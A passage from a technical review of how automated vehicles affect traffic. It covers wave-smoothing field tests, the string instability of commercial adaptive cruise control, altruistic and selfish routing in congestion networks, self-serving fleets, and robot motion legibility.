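One limitation is that the analysis counts only cars whose controller was on. Hayat and colleagues note that adaptive cruise control can switch itself off when another car cuts in closely or the car ahead brakes very hard. Traffic right behind an active controller is therefore more likely to have been fairly calm already, which would make the fleet look more effective than it was.

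The other is that the fleet was denser at some times and places than at others. Where it was dense, more drivers were close behind a controlled car. If those were also the most congested parts of the morning, drivers there would have gone more slowly and burned less fuel per second even without the fleet. Jang and colleagues instead attribute the lower speeds to the controlled cars holding back to open gaps, and both explanations could be partly right.

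The comparison could also understate the benefit. Waves travel backwards, so a driver 600 meters behind one controlled car may be in traffic that other controlled cars farther ahead have already calmed. The "far" group may therefore have benefited too. Switching the whole fleet between ordinary cruise control and wave-smoothing at random times each morning would have solved most of these problems.

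The project aimed to save at least 10% of energy, according to a US Department of Energy overview. In reviewing earlier work, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) cites a 12 to 16% cut in carbon dioxide, based on field data, from the 2025 journal version of Jang and colleagues' article. That would meet the goal. But any such figure depends on an assumption about what the traffic would have done without the fleet, and the review is not an independent check, because several of its authors worked on the Nashville test.

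### One car and one wave

Wednesday's run with a single RAV4 is a smaller test with a better comparison. Hayat and colleagues followed one wave in one lane, so the cars ahead of the RAV4 and the cars behind it met the same wave. In the leftmost lane, which had no controlled car, they saw the oscillations continue through the whole stretch. This makes it less likely that the wave was about to fade anyway, although two lanes of a highway never behave exactly alike.

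The effect was strong but local. Speed variance was 58 to 74% lower in the 200 meters behind the RAV4 than ahead of it, depending on the distance measured ahead. Oscillations started to reappear about 600 meters back. Over the full 1,400 meters behind the car, variance was 5% higher than over the same distance ahead. That fits the ring analyses, in which human drivers keep adding new disturbances.

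A rough calculation suggests that the fleet was about large enough to keep up with these. Nice and colleagues count one controlled car passing toward Nashville every 22 seconds on average. The cars used three of the four lanes, so each of those lanes got one about every 66 seconds. In slow traffic, at 10 meters per second, they would be 660 meters apart, and each would arrive about where the smoother traffic behind the previous one ended. At 30 meters per second, they would be 2 kilometers apart. The calculation rests on two uncertain assumptions: that the cars were evenly spaced with their controllers on, and that a Nissan working through its cruise-control settings could do as well as a RAV4 with direct control of its acceleration.

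The RAV4's speed was not always under automatic control either, because the controller could not switch on below 20 miles per hour. When it had switched off in slow traffic, the driver was supposed to follow its commands manually, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat.

### How much there is to save

To supply the missing counterfactual, Ji and colleagues calculate how much less a car would have emitted if it had driven smoothly through the same traffic. Their data come from the same cameras, cover 40 weekday mornings between May and July 2024, and involve no wave-smoothing fleet.

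From the average speeds on each short stretch of road, they reconstructed more than 500,000 trips. These are virtual trips, which follow the flow of traffic and leave out the quirks of individual drivers. For each one, they computed a smoother alternative under these constraints:

- It covers the same distance in the same time, with the same speed at the start and the end.
- It never gets ahead of the original trip, since that would mean driving through the car in front.
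- It never falls more than a set distance behind the original.

They then estimated the emissions of both versions with MOVES, the standard model of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

When the maximum distance was 0.1 mile (about 160 meters), a passenger car's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 9.80 to 14.08% on average, depending on the lane. The daily averages ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5%. The lowest was on a day when an incident closed several lanes and traffic was too slow to smooth within that distance limit. Heavy trucks could save far more, about 26 to 32%, because getting a larger mass moving again takes more energy.

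These numbers are estimates of what is possible, and no car has achieved them on the road. The calculation is optimistic because it uses the whole trip, including slowdowns that a real driver or controller could not yet know about. It is also conservative because it smooths one car at a time and leaves out any benefit to the cars behind. The percentages may not hold elsewhere. The same method gave only about 3% on a highway in Italy, though the recorded stretch there was barely half a mile long, and Ji and colleagues do not consider the two figures comparable.

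Drivers in earlier field experiments cut into long gaps and tailgated the cars that left them. The most useful result for coexistence is therefore that a car allowed to fall only 0.02 miles (about 32 meters) behind still saves 6 to 11%. With a limit of half a mile, the saving is less than twice as large. An extra 32 meters on top of a normal gap is noticeable, but a cautious person might leave as much. If a real controller could come close to these figures, a wave-smoothing car would not have to drive very strangely to be useful, at least where the waves are still mild.

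## When automated cars make traffic less stable

The Nashville cars ran software that researchers had written to help other drivers. Most cars that control their own speed use ordinary adaptive cruise control, which manufacturers sell as a convenience. It maintains the speed and following gap the driver chose and serves only the car's own occupants, so it counts as a self-interested agent. If such cars amplify disturbances more than the human drivers they replace, even a small share of them can do harm.

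### Seven models, all unstable

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. In each test, a lead car drove a preset sequence of speeds, including sudden dips of 6 to 20 miles per hour, and the test car followed with its adaptive cruise control on.

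Manufacturers keep the control software secret, so the team fitted a simple model to each car's recorded movements. In this model, the car's acceleration is

k₁ · (s − η − T·v) + k₂ · (u − v)

where s, v and u are the gap and the two cars' speeds, as in the ring analyses, η is the gap at standstill and T is the time gap that the car tries to keep. The coefficient k₁ measures how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and k₂ how strongly it reacts to the speed of the car ahead. The car learns the gap and the other car's speed only after a delay, τ. The team fitted the model twice for each car, at the shortest and longest following settings. All 14 fitted models were string unstable.

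To check this on the road, the team lined up seven identical cars behind a lead car, with cruise control set to the shortest following distance. The lead car slowed from 50 miles per hour to 44. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the seventh fell below 25 miles per hour, where its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The initial drop of 6 miles per hour had grown to more than 25, an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 miles per hour, so these models may understate the problem.

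### Why cruise control amplifies waves

The fitted model is the optimal velocity model in different notation, so the same stability condition applies. Without any delay, a car damps every wobble only if

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

With the values that Gunter and colleagues report, the left side is between 0.30 and 0.89. Even with instant sensors, none of the 14 models would reach half the threshold. The main problem is that the cars respond too weakly for the gaps they keep.

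A longer gap helps, but all seven cars reacted more weakly to the speed of the car ahead at the longest setting than at the shortest, which offset part of the benefit of the extra room. In simulations, disturbances still grew more slowly at the longest setting for most models, though the setting made almost no difference for two of them.

Delay makes traffic less stable, and for slow wobbles a delay of τ has nearly the same effect as shortening the time gap by τ. The fitted delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds and the time gaps from 0.54 to 2.05 seconds. For the model in the eight-car test, the delay was longer than the time gap at the shortest setting. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds in other production cars, and found that slight changes in the road's slope were enough to make a line of these cars unstable.

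Part of the delay is mechanical, since an engine or brake takes time to carry out a command. Sensors also contribute. According to *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025), designers cope with uncertain readings of the gap and speed by filtering them and making the system less reactive. In their review, *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) also attribute part of the delay to manufacturers prioritizing a smooth ride over a quick response. This spares the occupants many small corrections, but when the car ahead does slow down, their car reacts late and has to brake harder.

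### Whether the finding still holds

Current automated cars probably still make traffic less stable, although the evidence on them is thin. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial systems are still not string stable, and *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) describes them the same way, but both rely on tests of older cars. The American Automobile Association tested newer driver assistance in heavy traffic for its *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025). Drivers often had to intervene, and the association asked manufacturers to improve how the cars respond when someone cuts in. These results raise concerns about how well the systems handle traffic, but the association didn't measure how disturbances grow from one car to the next.

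It is less clear whether people do better. Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers and caution that cruise control could still outperform them. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* that cruise control does not outperform human drivers. No stop-and-go waves formed in a line of 25 human-driven cars on a highway in Hefei, China. When they simulated the same line with cruise control, using Gunter and colleagues' parameters, waves appeared and the cars burned 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel.

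The fuel figures deserve little weight. Even in the calmest scenario, the simulated cars' typical acceleration was over 6 meters per second squared, close to the rate of emergency braking. Traffic in that scenario also averaged 28 kilometers per hour, about half the slowest speed in the two-car tests that the parameters came from.

The result for people conflicts with an earlier experiment too. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that disturbances grew along lines of human drivers on a test track. Three researchers worked on both papers. The track drivers were told to follow closely whenever it was safe, which might explain some of the difference.

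### When one smoothing car is no longer enough

Testing each car separately is of little use on a highway, as on the ring, because the human drivers fail the test no matter what the automated car does. An automated car can also meet the standard without helping anyone if it passes every wave on unchanged.

Head-to-tail string stability is a property of the group as a whole. *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety* (2024) defines a group as stable in this sense if speed disturbances of every frequency are smaller at the last car than at the first. As on the ring, the ratio of the last car's disturbance to the first car's is the product of the individual cars' factors, and *Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2020) states the condition in this form.

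Suppose that a smoothing car cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size and that 20 cars follow it. Human drivers multiply a disturbance by 1.1, as in the earlier ring example, and cars on cruise control multiply it by 1.23, as in the eight-car test. If k of the 20 followers use cruise control, the group passes as long as

0.1 × 1.1²⁰⁻ᵏ × 1.23ᵏ < 1

| Followers on cruise control | Share of followers | Disturbance at the tail, relative to the head |
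|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.06 |
| 20 | 100% | 6.28 |

The smoothing car can no longer compensate once the share of cruise-control cars reaches about 18%, between the third and fourth such car. That threshold depends heavily on how people drive on a given road, and so does whether cruise control makes traffic worse at all. If drivers multiply disturbances by only 1.024, which follows from Bahavarnia and Taha's values, the smoothing car can cope with nine cruise-control cars. If they multiply them by 1.35, as in the field data that Giammarino and colleagues use, it fails even with none, and replacing people with cruise control would make the traffic calmer.

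These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The factor of 1.23 comes from one line of cars at the shortest setting, and real factors vary with the frequency of the wobble.

The whole-group test also ignores the order of the cars, which does not affect the product. If the smoothing car drives ahead of three cruise-control cars, nobody experiences a disturbance larger than the original. If it drives behind them, the group still scores 0.94, but the driver just ahead of the smoothing car experiences a disturbance more than nine times the original. *Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* acknowledges that a group can pass the test and still have a collision. Passing is good evidence that traffic behind the group will be calmer, but the safety of the people in the group needs a separate check.

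### Three sources of harm

Apart from the routes it chooses, an automated car can make traffic worse because its designers didn't try to improve traffic flow, because they tried but tuned it badly, or because its design works for a single car but fails when many cars use it.

Commercial cruise control is the clearest case of a system that nobody designed to help traffic. In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) tested ten production cars of different brands in Hungary, varying their order and settings. They confirmed that lines of these cars are unstable, and they expect higher energy use and new safety risks as the share of such cars grows. Korbmacher and colleagues describe an earlier test in which a team drove seven cars with cruise control and lane centering for almost 500 kilometers on public roads. Lines of more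 than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk collisions.

Bad tuning can stop an automated car from smoothing traffic. On the Arizona ring, the waves returned when the observer set the target speed to 8.0 meters per second instead of 7.5. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues show that a single coefficient can make a large difference. They put six automated research cars into lines of different lengths. With nine followers in the line, disturbances grew much more slowly than with human drivers alone. With 12 or 19, there was no significant effect on the waves. The automated cars still kept longer gaps than people, so the longest line took up 15 to 20% more road and carried fewer cars per hour.

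The team then simulated that line with other settings. When they raised the reaction to the speed of the car ahead from 0.3 to 1, disturbances grew more slowly and the line became slightly shorter. When they lowered it to 0.2, the fifteenth car ran into the fourteenth as the line was starting up.

A car can also seem harmless until many others follow it. *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that could not hold a steady speed on German motorways in 2023, even when the car ahead did. Its speed swung by about 0.9 meters per second in each direction every 27 seconds. This raised the car's own fuel use by only about 1%.

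The team then simulated lines of cruise-control cars behind a leader whose speed swung in the same way. In five-car lines, the swing raised the cars' typical acceleration by 50% and barely affected traffic flow. In 20-car lines, it raised acceleration by 111% and reduced flow by 1.5%. Donà and colleagues note that the simulation may exaggerate these effects, because real systems probably ignore some small changes in speed. On the road, though, the car following the one whose speed swung failed to damp the motion.

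Short tests can miss this kind of failure. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) that a moderately long line of string-unstable cars can still damp some disturbances. A manufacturer that tests one car, or a few cars on a few disturbances, could honestly conclude that nothing is wrong.

### Who would retune the software

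It seems technically possible for manufacturers to fix this instability by changing the cars' software. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues' simulations suggest that a stronger response can calm traffic without taking up more road. Korbmacher and colleagues report broad agreement that letting cars exchange data by radio also improves stability. *Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) calculates that a controller has more settings that damp waves if it also monitors the cars behind. In *Implementation and Experimental Validation of Data-Driven Predictive Control for Dissipating Stop-and-Go Waves*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues dissipated waves among miniature robot cars by controlling one or a few of them, although the "human" drivers were robots following a formula.

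It is less clear why a manufacturer would design its cars to smooth traffic. Buyers can feel a jerky ride, but they can't feel the wave that forms behind their car. At the average growth rate in the eight-car test, the first follower would have slowed by about 7 miles per hour, hardly more than the lead car, while the driver who had to take over was six cars farther back. A manufacturer whose cars make up a tenth of the traffic can expect only about a tenth of the people behind them to be its own customers, and even those customers would not know which car had helped them. The owner does get some of the benefit, since the smoothing car in Jang and colleagues' simulations saved more fuel than the average car in its line. But this saving would have to compete with comfort as a selling point.

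Regulators have a better reason to act because they are responsible for everyone on the road, but vehicle rules usually leave out effects on traffic. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that cruise control faced no legal requirements before it went on sale, because it counts as a comfort feature and the driver remains responsible. They recommend requiring string stability of cruise control and of every automated system that comes after it.

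Liability may also change how manufacturers tune their cars. Some cars in Germany have both ordinary cruise control and an automated system that takes over responsibility for driving in slow motorway traffic. When testers compared the two in the same car in 2023, cruise control typically made a slowdown 31% deeper than that of the car ahead, while the automated system made it 17% shallower. Both kept nearly the same gap to the car ahead, but the automated system reacted in 0.8 seconds and cruise control in 2.6. The test covered only one car, at speeds up to 60 kilometers per hour, but it suggests that manufacturers can build a more stable system when they have a reason to make it react quickly. Liability for crashes is an imperfect substitute for a rule about traffic flow, because a manufacturer could also avoid crashes by leaving very long gaps, delaying everyone behind.

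## When choosing routes for the common good helps, harms or changes nothing

A car can drive smoothly and still slow other people down by choosing a crowded road. When a system-optimizing car takes a longer road to spare others, the road it leaves becomes a little faster, which attracts other drivers. Depending on the road network, their response may preserve nearly all of the benefit, cancel it, or make total travel time higher than before.

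### Pigou's two roads with some optimizers

In Pigou's example, when all the drivers are human, everyone ends up on the variable road. The travel time on that road, in hours, equals the fraction of traffic using it, so every trip lasts an hour.

Now suppose system-optimizing cars replace some of the drivers. They compare roads by marginal social cost, which is a car's own travel time plus the delay it adds for everyone else. On the fixed road this is 1 hour, since an extra car there delays nobody. On the variable road it is x + x = 2x hours, where x is the fraction of traffic on it. Optimizers therefore choose the fixed road as long as more than half of all cars are on the variable road. If optimizers make up a share a ≤ 1/2 of all cars, the average trip takes a + (1 − a)² hours.

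| Share of optimizers | People's trip (minutes) | Optimizers' average trip (minutes) | Average of all trips (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | – | 60 |
| 10% | 54 | 60 | 54.6 |
| 25% | 45 | 60 | 48.8 |
| 50% | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 75% | 30 | 50 | 45 |

In *Modeling and Analysis of Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Anarchists and Socialist Traffic* (2019), a central planner routes the unselfish part of the traffic, and the paper's formula gives the same averages. When optimizers make up 10% of traffic, the average falls from 1 hour to 0.91, more than a third of the possible improvement. Raising their share above 50% brings no further improvement.

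Nobody's trip is longer than before, but an owner who could switch the car to a selfish setting would have good reason to.

### Conditions for each outcome

Pigou's example is unusually favorable because nobody used the slow road before the optimizers arrived, so nobody could leave it in response. Yi and Wei analyze other networks. In their model, people choose routes by total travel time, and optimizers choose them by total marginal social cost. Traffic settles when neither group can do better by its own measure.

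Total travel time cannot rise if no route carries more human drivers than it did before the optimizers came. The optimizers could then reproduce the old traffic by filling exactly the places that human drivers left. Since they choose routes that keep the total as low as possible given what human drivers do, the total can't be higher than it was before. The condition always holds if every trip passes through the same junctions in the same order and drivers choose only between parallel roads from one junction to the next.

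Optimizers change nothing if all routes take the same time when empty. Yi and Wei assume that the travel time on each road is k·fⁿ + b, where f is the traffic, b is the time on an empty road and n is the same everywhere. The marginal social cost is then (n + 1)·k·fⁿ + b, so optimizers give congestion n + 1 times as much weight as people do, but give the empty-road time the same weight. If the empty-road time is equal on every route, the routes differ only in congestion, and both groups rank them in the same order. Altruistic routing may therefore achieve very little in a city whose main alternatives are about equally long.

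Total travel time can rise when the optimizers' best route is one that nobody used before. Yi and Wei give a test for this when optimizers are a small share of travelers and travel times rise linearly with traffic. They add the extra time the new route takes, compared with the routes people use, to the change in people's travel time as traffic moves to the new route. That change is negative if people's trips get faster. If the sum is positive, the first optimizers make the system worse.

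### A network where helping backfires

Yi and Wei demonstrate this on a variant of the network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess used to show that a new road can make everyone's trip longer. Drivers travel from S to T. They can go through junction A, through junction B, or through both by way of a connecting road, and there is also a direct road. With f as the fraction of all traffic on a road, the travel times are:

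- S to A: 1 + 10f
- A to T: 8 + 5f
- S to B: 7 + 2f
- B to T: 1 + 5f
- A to B: 1 + 3f
- S to T directly: 18.3 + f

With only people on the road, solving for the user equilibrium gives a travel time of about 13.89 on every route in use.

| Route | Share of drivers | Travel time | Marginal social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–A–T | 3.2% | 13.89 | 18.78 |
| S–B–T | 52.7% | 13.89 | 19.78 |
| S–A–B–T | 44.1% | 13.89 | 24.78 |
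| Direct road | 0% | 18.30 | 18.30 |

No self-interested driver would take the direct road, but the optimizers choose it because it has the lowest marginal social cost. The first optimizers to switch each take 4.41 longer than before. If everyone else kept to their routes, removing a car from S–A–T would save the other drivers 4.89 in total, which would outweigh that delay.

But people change routes as roads clear, because the route through both junctions, S–A–B–T, becomes more attractive. For every 100 cars that move to the direct road, S–A–T ends up with 44 fewer cars and S–B–T with 78 fewer, while S–A–B–T gains 22. S–A–B–T is the worst route for extra cars because it uses both of the roads that congestion slows the most. After this rerouting, each optimizer saves the others only about 4.38, slightly less than the 4.41 it gives up.

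The harm is tiny, with total travel time peaking at roughly 0.09% above the all-human level when about 4.5% of cars are optimizers. If the times are in minutes, the increase is less than a second per trip. With more optimizers, total travel time eventually falls below the all-human level.

This loss falls entirely on the optimizers' passengers, who travel about 32% longer at the peak, while human drivers' trips are 1.4% shorter than before. The network meets the standard that human drivers must not end up worse off, but total travel time still rises. The passengers might reasonably object to losing so much time for no overall benefit.

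The result also depends on how fast the direct road is. In Yi and Wei's original version, the road takes 11 + 7f, which is fast enough for ordinary drivers to use it. On that network, the total falls overall as the share of optimizers grows, although it stays flat over some ranges.

### Planning for how people respond

The optimizers in this example err by treating people's routes as fixed. Better coordination among the optimizers would not help. Yi and Wei prove that a central controller that routes all the automated cars together, but also takes people's routes as given, reaches the same equilibrium if travel times are convex (each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before).

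A planner that predicts how human drivers will reroute need never do worse than the all-human baseline. It can always send its cars along the routes that the drivers they replaced would have taken, in the same proportions. The remaining drivers then face the same travel times as before and have no reason to change. The planner should choose other routes only if total travel time would be lower after people have responded. Researchers call this approach Stackelberg routing, after a model in which one party moves first and the other reacts.

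On the Braess variant, such a planner would keep its cars off the direct road. If it also sent 4.5% of all cars along S–A–T, which only 3.2% of drivers took before, people would leave that route and total travel time would fall by about 0.4%. Its passengers' trips would be less than 1% longer than at the start. The reduction in total travel time would be about five times the increase caused by the same number of shortsighted optimizers.

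The guarantee depends on how accurately the planner models people. If they respond differently than it predicts, the total could still rise. Even with an accurate model, the guarantee rules out harm but doesn't ensure any benefit.

*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* shows how long a planner may have to wait for a benefit from routing cars for the common good. It models a weaving ramp, a short stretch of highway where cars enter and leave close together. Drivers continuing along the highway in the lane next to the ramp can stay among the merging cars or move to the inner lane. In the model, too many move over, so the planner uses automated cars to correct the balance. The model assumes that people know the resulting delays and pick the faster option.

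In the main example, nothing improves until about 60% of the cars facing this choice are automated. Delay then falls, reaches its minimum at around 70% and stays there. At first, people cancel out the planner's efforts. Each automated car that stays near the ramp makes that lane slightly slower, which leads a person to move over, until no people are left in the lane. The threshold equals the fraction of drivers who would have stayed in the lane in an all-human system. In Pigou's example that fraction is zero, so even the first optimizer helps.

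Varied attitudes delay the improvement further, from 65% to about 75% in another example with several types of automated cars and human drivers who give different weights to other people's delay. These percentages come from equations that the researchers fitted to simulated traffic, and the equations suit free-flowing roads better than jammed ones, so the exact figures mean little for any real ramp. The plateau is more credible because it follows from people choosing the faster lane, and it is evidence against the idea that a small minority of helpful agents is always enough.

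### Rules that ignore the map

A planner needs a map, current traffic data and a model of how people choose. Giving every car a rule that evaluates each road separately, such as marginal social cost, would be much simpler. Brown and Marden (2019) prove in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* that no useful rule of this kind is safe on every network.

The classic road toll charges each driver for the delay they cause others. A driver who gives the toll full weight chooses routes like a system-optimizing car, while one who ignores it chooses like a self-interested person. The theorem covers tolls that depend only on each road's own travel-time function and traffic, and it allows drivers to differ widely in how much they care about paying. Any such toll that improves the worst-case ratio between actual and optimal travel time must increase total travel time on some network.

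Their example again uses a Braess network. Each of the two outer routes has a road that always takes 1 hour and a road whose travel time in hours equals the traffic on it. A connector that takes no time lets drivers combine the two congestible roads, and a separate bypass always takes 3 hours. Two units of traffic need to get across.

Without tolls, the drivers split evenly between the outer routes and take 2 hours each, for a total of 4, which is the optimum. If half the drivers give full weight to the toll, they all move to the bypass and take 3 hours. The others switch to the connector. Each of them now uses both congestible roads instead of one, so those roads are as busy as before and their trips still take 2 hours. The total rises to 5.

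This theorem does not apply to a rule that uses information about the whole network, or to a planner of the kind described above. Some kinds of network are also safe. Brown and Marden show that suitable tolls never increase total travel time on parallel roads. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) extends this to networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, as long as every driver may use every route. On these networks, adding optimizers never increases total travel time.

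The requirement that everyone may use every route is easy to overlook, and automated cars could well fail to meet it, for example if their operator has approved them only for certain streets. Suppose that half the traffic is automated and that there are three parallel roads:

- Road A takes twice as many hours as the fraction of traffic on it.
- Road B always takes just under 2 hours.
- Road C always takes 1 hour but is closed to automated cars.

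If all cars are self-interested, the automated ones take A, people take C and every trip lasts an hour. If the automated cars become system optimizers, they begin moving to B, because each car on A adds 2 hours to total travel time and would add less on B. This makes A slightly faster than C, so people move to A and fill it up again. In the end the automated cars take nearly 2 hours each, people still take 1 hour, and the average trip is almost half again as long. If the automated cars could use C, they would go there and do no harm.

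This is as bad as it can get when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proves that on networks built end to end or side by side, optimizers with limited access can multiply total travel time by at most

1 + p · min(s, 1 − s)

where s is the share of optimizers and p is the highest power of traffic in the travel-time formulas. With straight-line travel times (p = 1), the limit is 1.1 at a 10% share and 1.5 at 50%. With the fourth power, which traffic engineers commonly use, it is 1.4 at 10% and 3 at 50%.

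This is partly reassuring for a minority, since the possible harm shrinks with the share, but even a 10% share could in principle make steeply congested roads 40% worse. Brown's bound describes the worst possible network and doesn't measure how often real cities come close to it. It also doesn't apply to either Braess example, because a connecting road between two routes breaks the pattern of end-to-end and side-by-side roads.

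### How altruistic to make the cars

A designer who doesn't know how many cars will be automated could choose a compromise between selfish and system-optimizing routing. In an earlier paper, *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Hill and Brown have cars weigh each road by t + α·f·t′, where t is the travel time, f·t′ is the delay that one more car causes others, and α ranges from 0 (selfish) to 1 (fully system-optimizing).

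Setting the dial too low leaves much of the cost of self-interest in place even when all cars are automated. Setting it too high risks harm while only half of them are. Hill and Brown choose the α at which the worst cases of these two problems are equal. For straight-line travel times, solving their equation gives these figures:

| Setting | All cars automated: worst total relative to the optimum | Half automated: worst total relative to all-selfish traffic |
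|---|---|---|
| Selfish (α = 0) | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Compromise (α ≈ 0.29) | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Fully system-optimizing (α = 1) | 1.00 | 1.50 |

If travel times rise with the fourth power of traffic, the best setting drops to about 0.22 and both worst cases are about 1.43.

These settings are probably too cautious for a city that knows its own roads. They are designed for the worst network in a class, and the harm they prevent again depends on automated cars being unable to use every route. If the cars can use every route, Hill and Brown's later theorem shows that full altruism is harmless on the same class of networks. Opening more roads to automated cars could therefore be a better remedy than making the cars more selfish. The compromise makes more sense for a manufacturer that has to sell the same software everywhere.

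### Fleets that serve themselves

The commercial operators most likely to coordinate many cars have little reason to minimize everyone's travel time. The COeXISTENCE project at Jagiellonian University in Kraków simulates what happens when they serve their own customers instead. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the study with two routes across a river.

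Jamróz and colleagues simulated 400 days of commuting by 1,000 drivers. Each day, people chose a route based on their estimates of the travel times and their fixed personal tastes, except for a tenth of the time, when they picked at random. After each trip, they updated their estimate for that route, giving the old estimate 80% of the weight and the latest experience 20%. On day 200, a coordinated fleet replaced some of the drivers. Each day from then on, the fleet's operator knew exactly how many people would take each route and divided its cars accordingly. The researchers compared days 101 to 200 with days 301 to 400, when traffic had settled again in most cases.

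Small self-serving fleets gained at other people's expense. The simulation's travel-time formulas show why. Before the fleet arrives, about 66% of drivers take the short route. If 100 of the 1,000 cars join the fleet, the operator sends all of them on the short route, including the 34 or so that would have taken the long one. If the 900 remaining human drivers keep their old split, each fleet car saves about 26 seconds compared with the old average, and the human drivers lose an average of about 26 seconds each.

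With a large fleet the effect reverses, because the operator moves more of its own cars to the long route. With 500 fleet cars, the same rough calculation shows people saving about 13 seconds on average and fleet cars only about 2. In the full simulation, where people keep learning, the effect reversed at a fleet share of around 25%.

The size of the effect also depended on how drivers chose routes and how heavy traffic was. Fleets gained most at others' expense when traffic was light to moderate and drivers had strong personal preferences for one route. In very heavy traffic there was little to gain. When drivers chose almost entirely by travel time, fleets and human drivers both tended to benefit, and human drivers benefited more, probably because an operator can gain less at the expense of drivers who respond quickly when a road slows down.

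A fleet that minimized everyone's combined travel time reduced the average but widened the gap between the fastest and slowest trips. It kept some cars on a much slower road so that the rest could travel faster.

These results all come from simulations with two routes and an operator that predicts people perfectly. Jamróz and colleagues argue that real cities would give fleets even more opportunities because their networks are more complex. That may be true, but real operators would also have worse information and face drivers with live navigation. In the project's Ingolstadt simulation, people's trips also became longer even though no operator coordinated the automated cars, so coordination does not seem necessary for automated cars to delay people.

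### When self-interest helps everyone

Self-interested automated cars can also benefit human drivers. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) used reinforcement learning to train cars in simulation to choose lanes. Each car sensed traffic within 100 meters and aimed only to maximize its own speed, without central coordination. In a range of scenarios, the traffic settled into patterns that benefited both the automated cars and the human drivers, which the researchers call collective rationality.

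The benefit comes from separating automated cars from human drivers. In the paper's illustration, automated cars can keep shorter gaps than people, but when the two groups are thoroughly mixed, they all travel at the same speed. Suppose that to keep up that speed while driving separately, the automated cars would need 35% of the road's width and the human drivers 55%. If the groups separate, they can share the remaining 10% and both go faster. If the two figures add up to more than 100%, separating cannot help both.

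This is consistent with the routing studies, because the gains come from different sources. In Jamróz and colleagues' work, automated cars differ from human-driven ones only in how they choose routes, and a small fleet can gain by crowding a road that others also want to use. In Chen and colleagues' example, automated cars take up less road when they follow one another, so a car that joins other automated cars for its own benefit also frees space for people.

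It is uncertain how far this extends. Chen and colleagues had earlier found evidence of the same pattern in real traffic, but that traffic was a mix of human-driven cars and trucks. For automated cars, there is so far only the simulation and a theoretical model, both of which concern lanes on one road. Still, these results are a reason to consider agents' capabilities as well as their aims, because a self-interested agent that uses a shared resource more efficiently may do people more good than a well-meaning one that misjudges how they will respond.

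## What it means for an agent to be predictable, legible or optimal

People have to anticipate automated agents just as the agents' designers have to anticipate people. Robotics researchers have studied what makes robots easy or hard to anticipate, mostly with robots that reach for objects while a person watches. Many assumed that a robot that moves as people expect also makes its intentions clear. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that these are different properties that often conflict.

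### Guessing the motion and guessing the goal

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines predictable motion as motion that "matches what an observer would expect, given the goal." For example, an observer who knows that someone wants coffee can guess that they will pour beans into the grinder. Legible motion "enables an observer to quickly and confidently infer the correct goal." An observer who doesn't know the goal can guess that someone wants coffee after seeing them pour the beans.

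Both formulas use a cost function C, which stands for whatever the observer thinks the agent is trying to keep low, such as the length of its path. The predictability of a motion ξ is

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

The cheapest motion is therefore the most predictable, and each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

For legibility, the observer has seen the motion from the start S to some point Q and compares the possible goals. The probability of a goal G is proportional to

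P(G) · exp(−C[S→Q] − V(Q)) / exp(−V(S))

where P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, C[S→Q] is the cost so far, V(Q) is the lowest possible cost of continuing from Q to G, and V(S) is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip to G. A goal loses probability to the extent that the motion so far would be a detour on the way to it. Legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal G* over the course of the motion:

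legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | motion up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, for example, so that a correct guess counts for more if it comes early.

### An arm that could go left or right

Suppose a robot's hand can reach for an object on the left or one on the right. Both seem equally likely, and the easiest path to either takes 10 units of effort. The robot's target is the object on the right. Its hand can start straight ahead, which is consistent with the easiest path to either object, or lean to the right early.

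| Start | Total cost if the goal is right | Total cost if the goal is left | Observer's belief in "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Early lean to the right | 11 | 13 | 88% |

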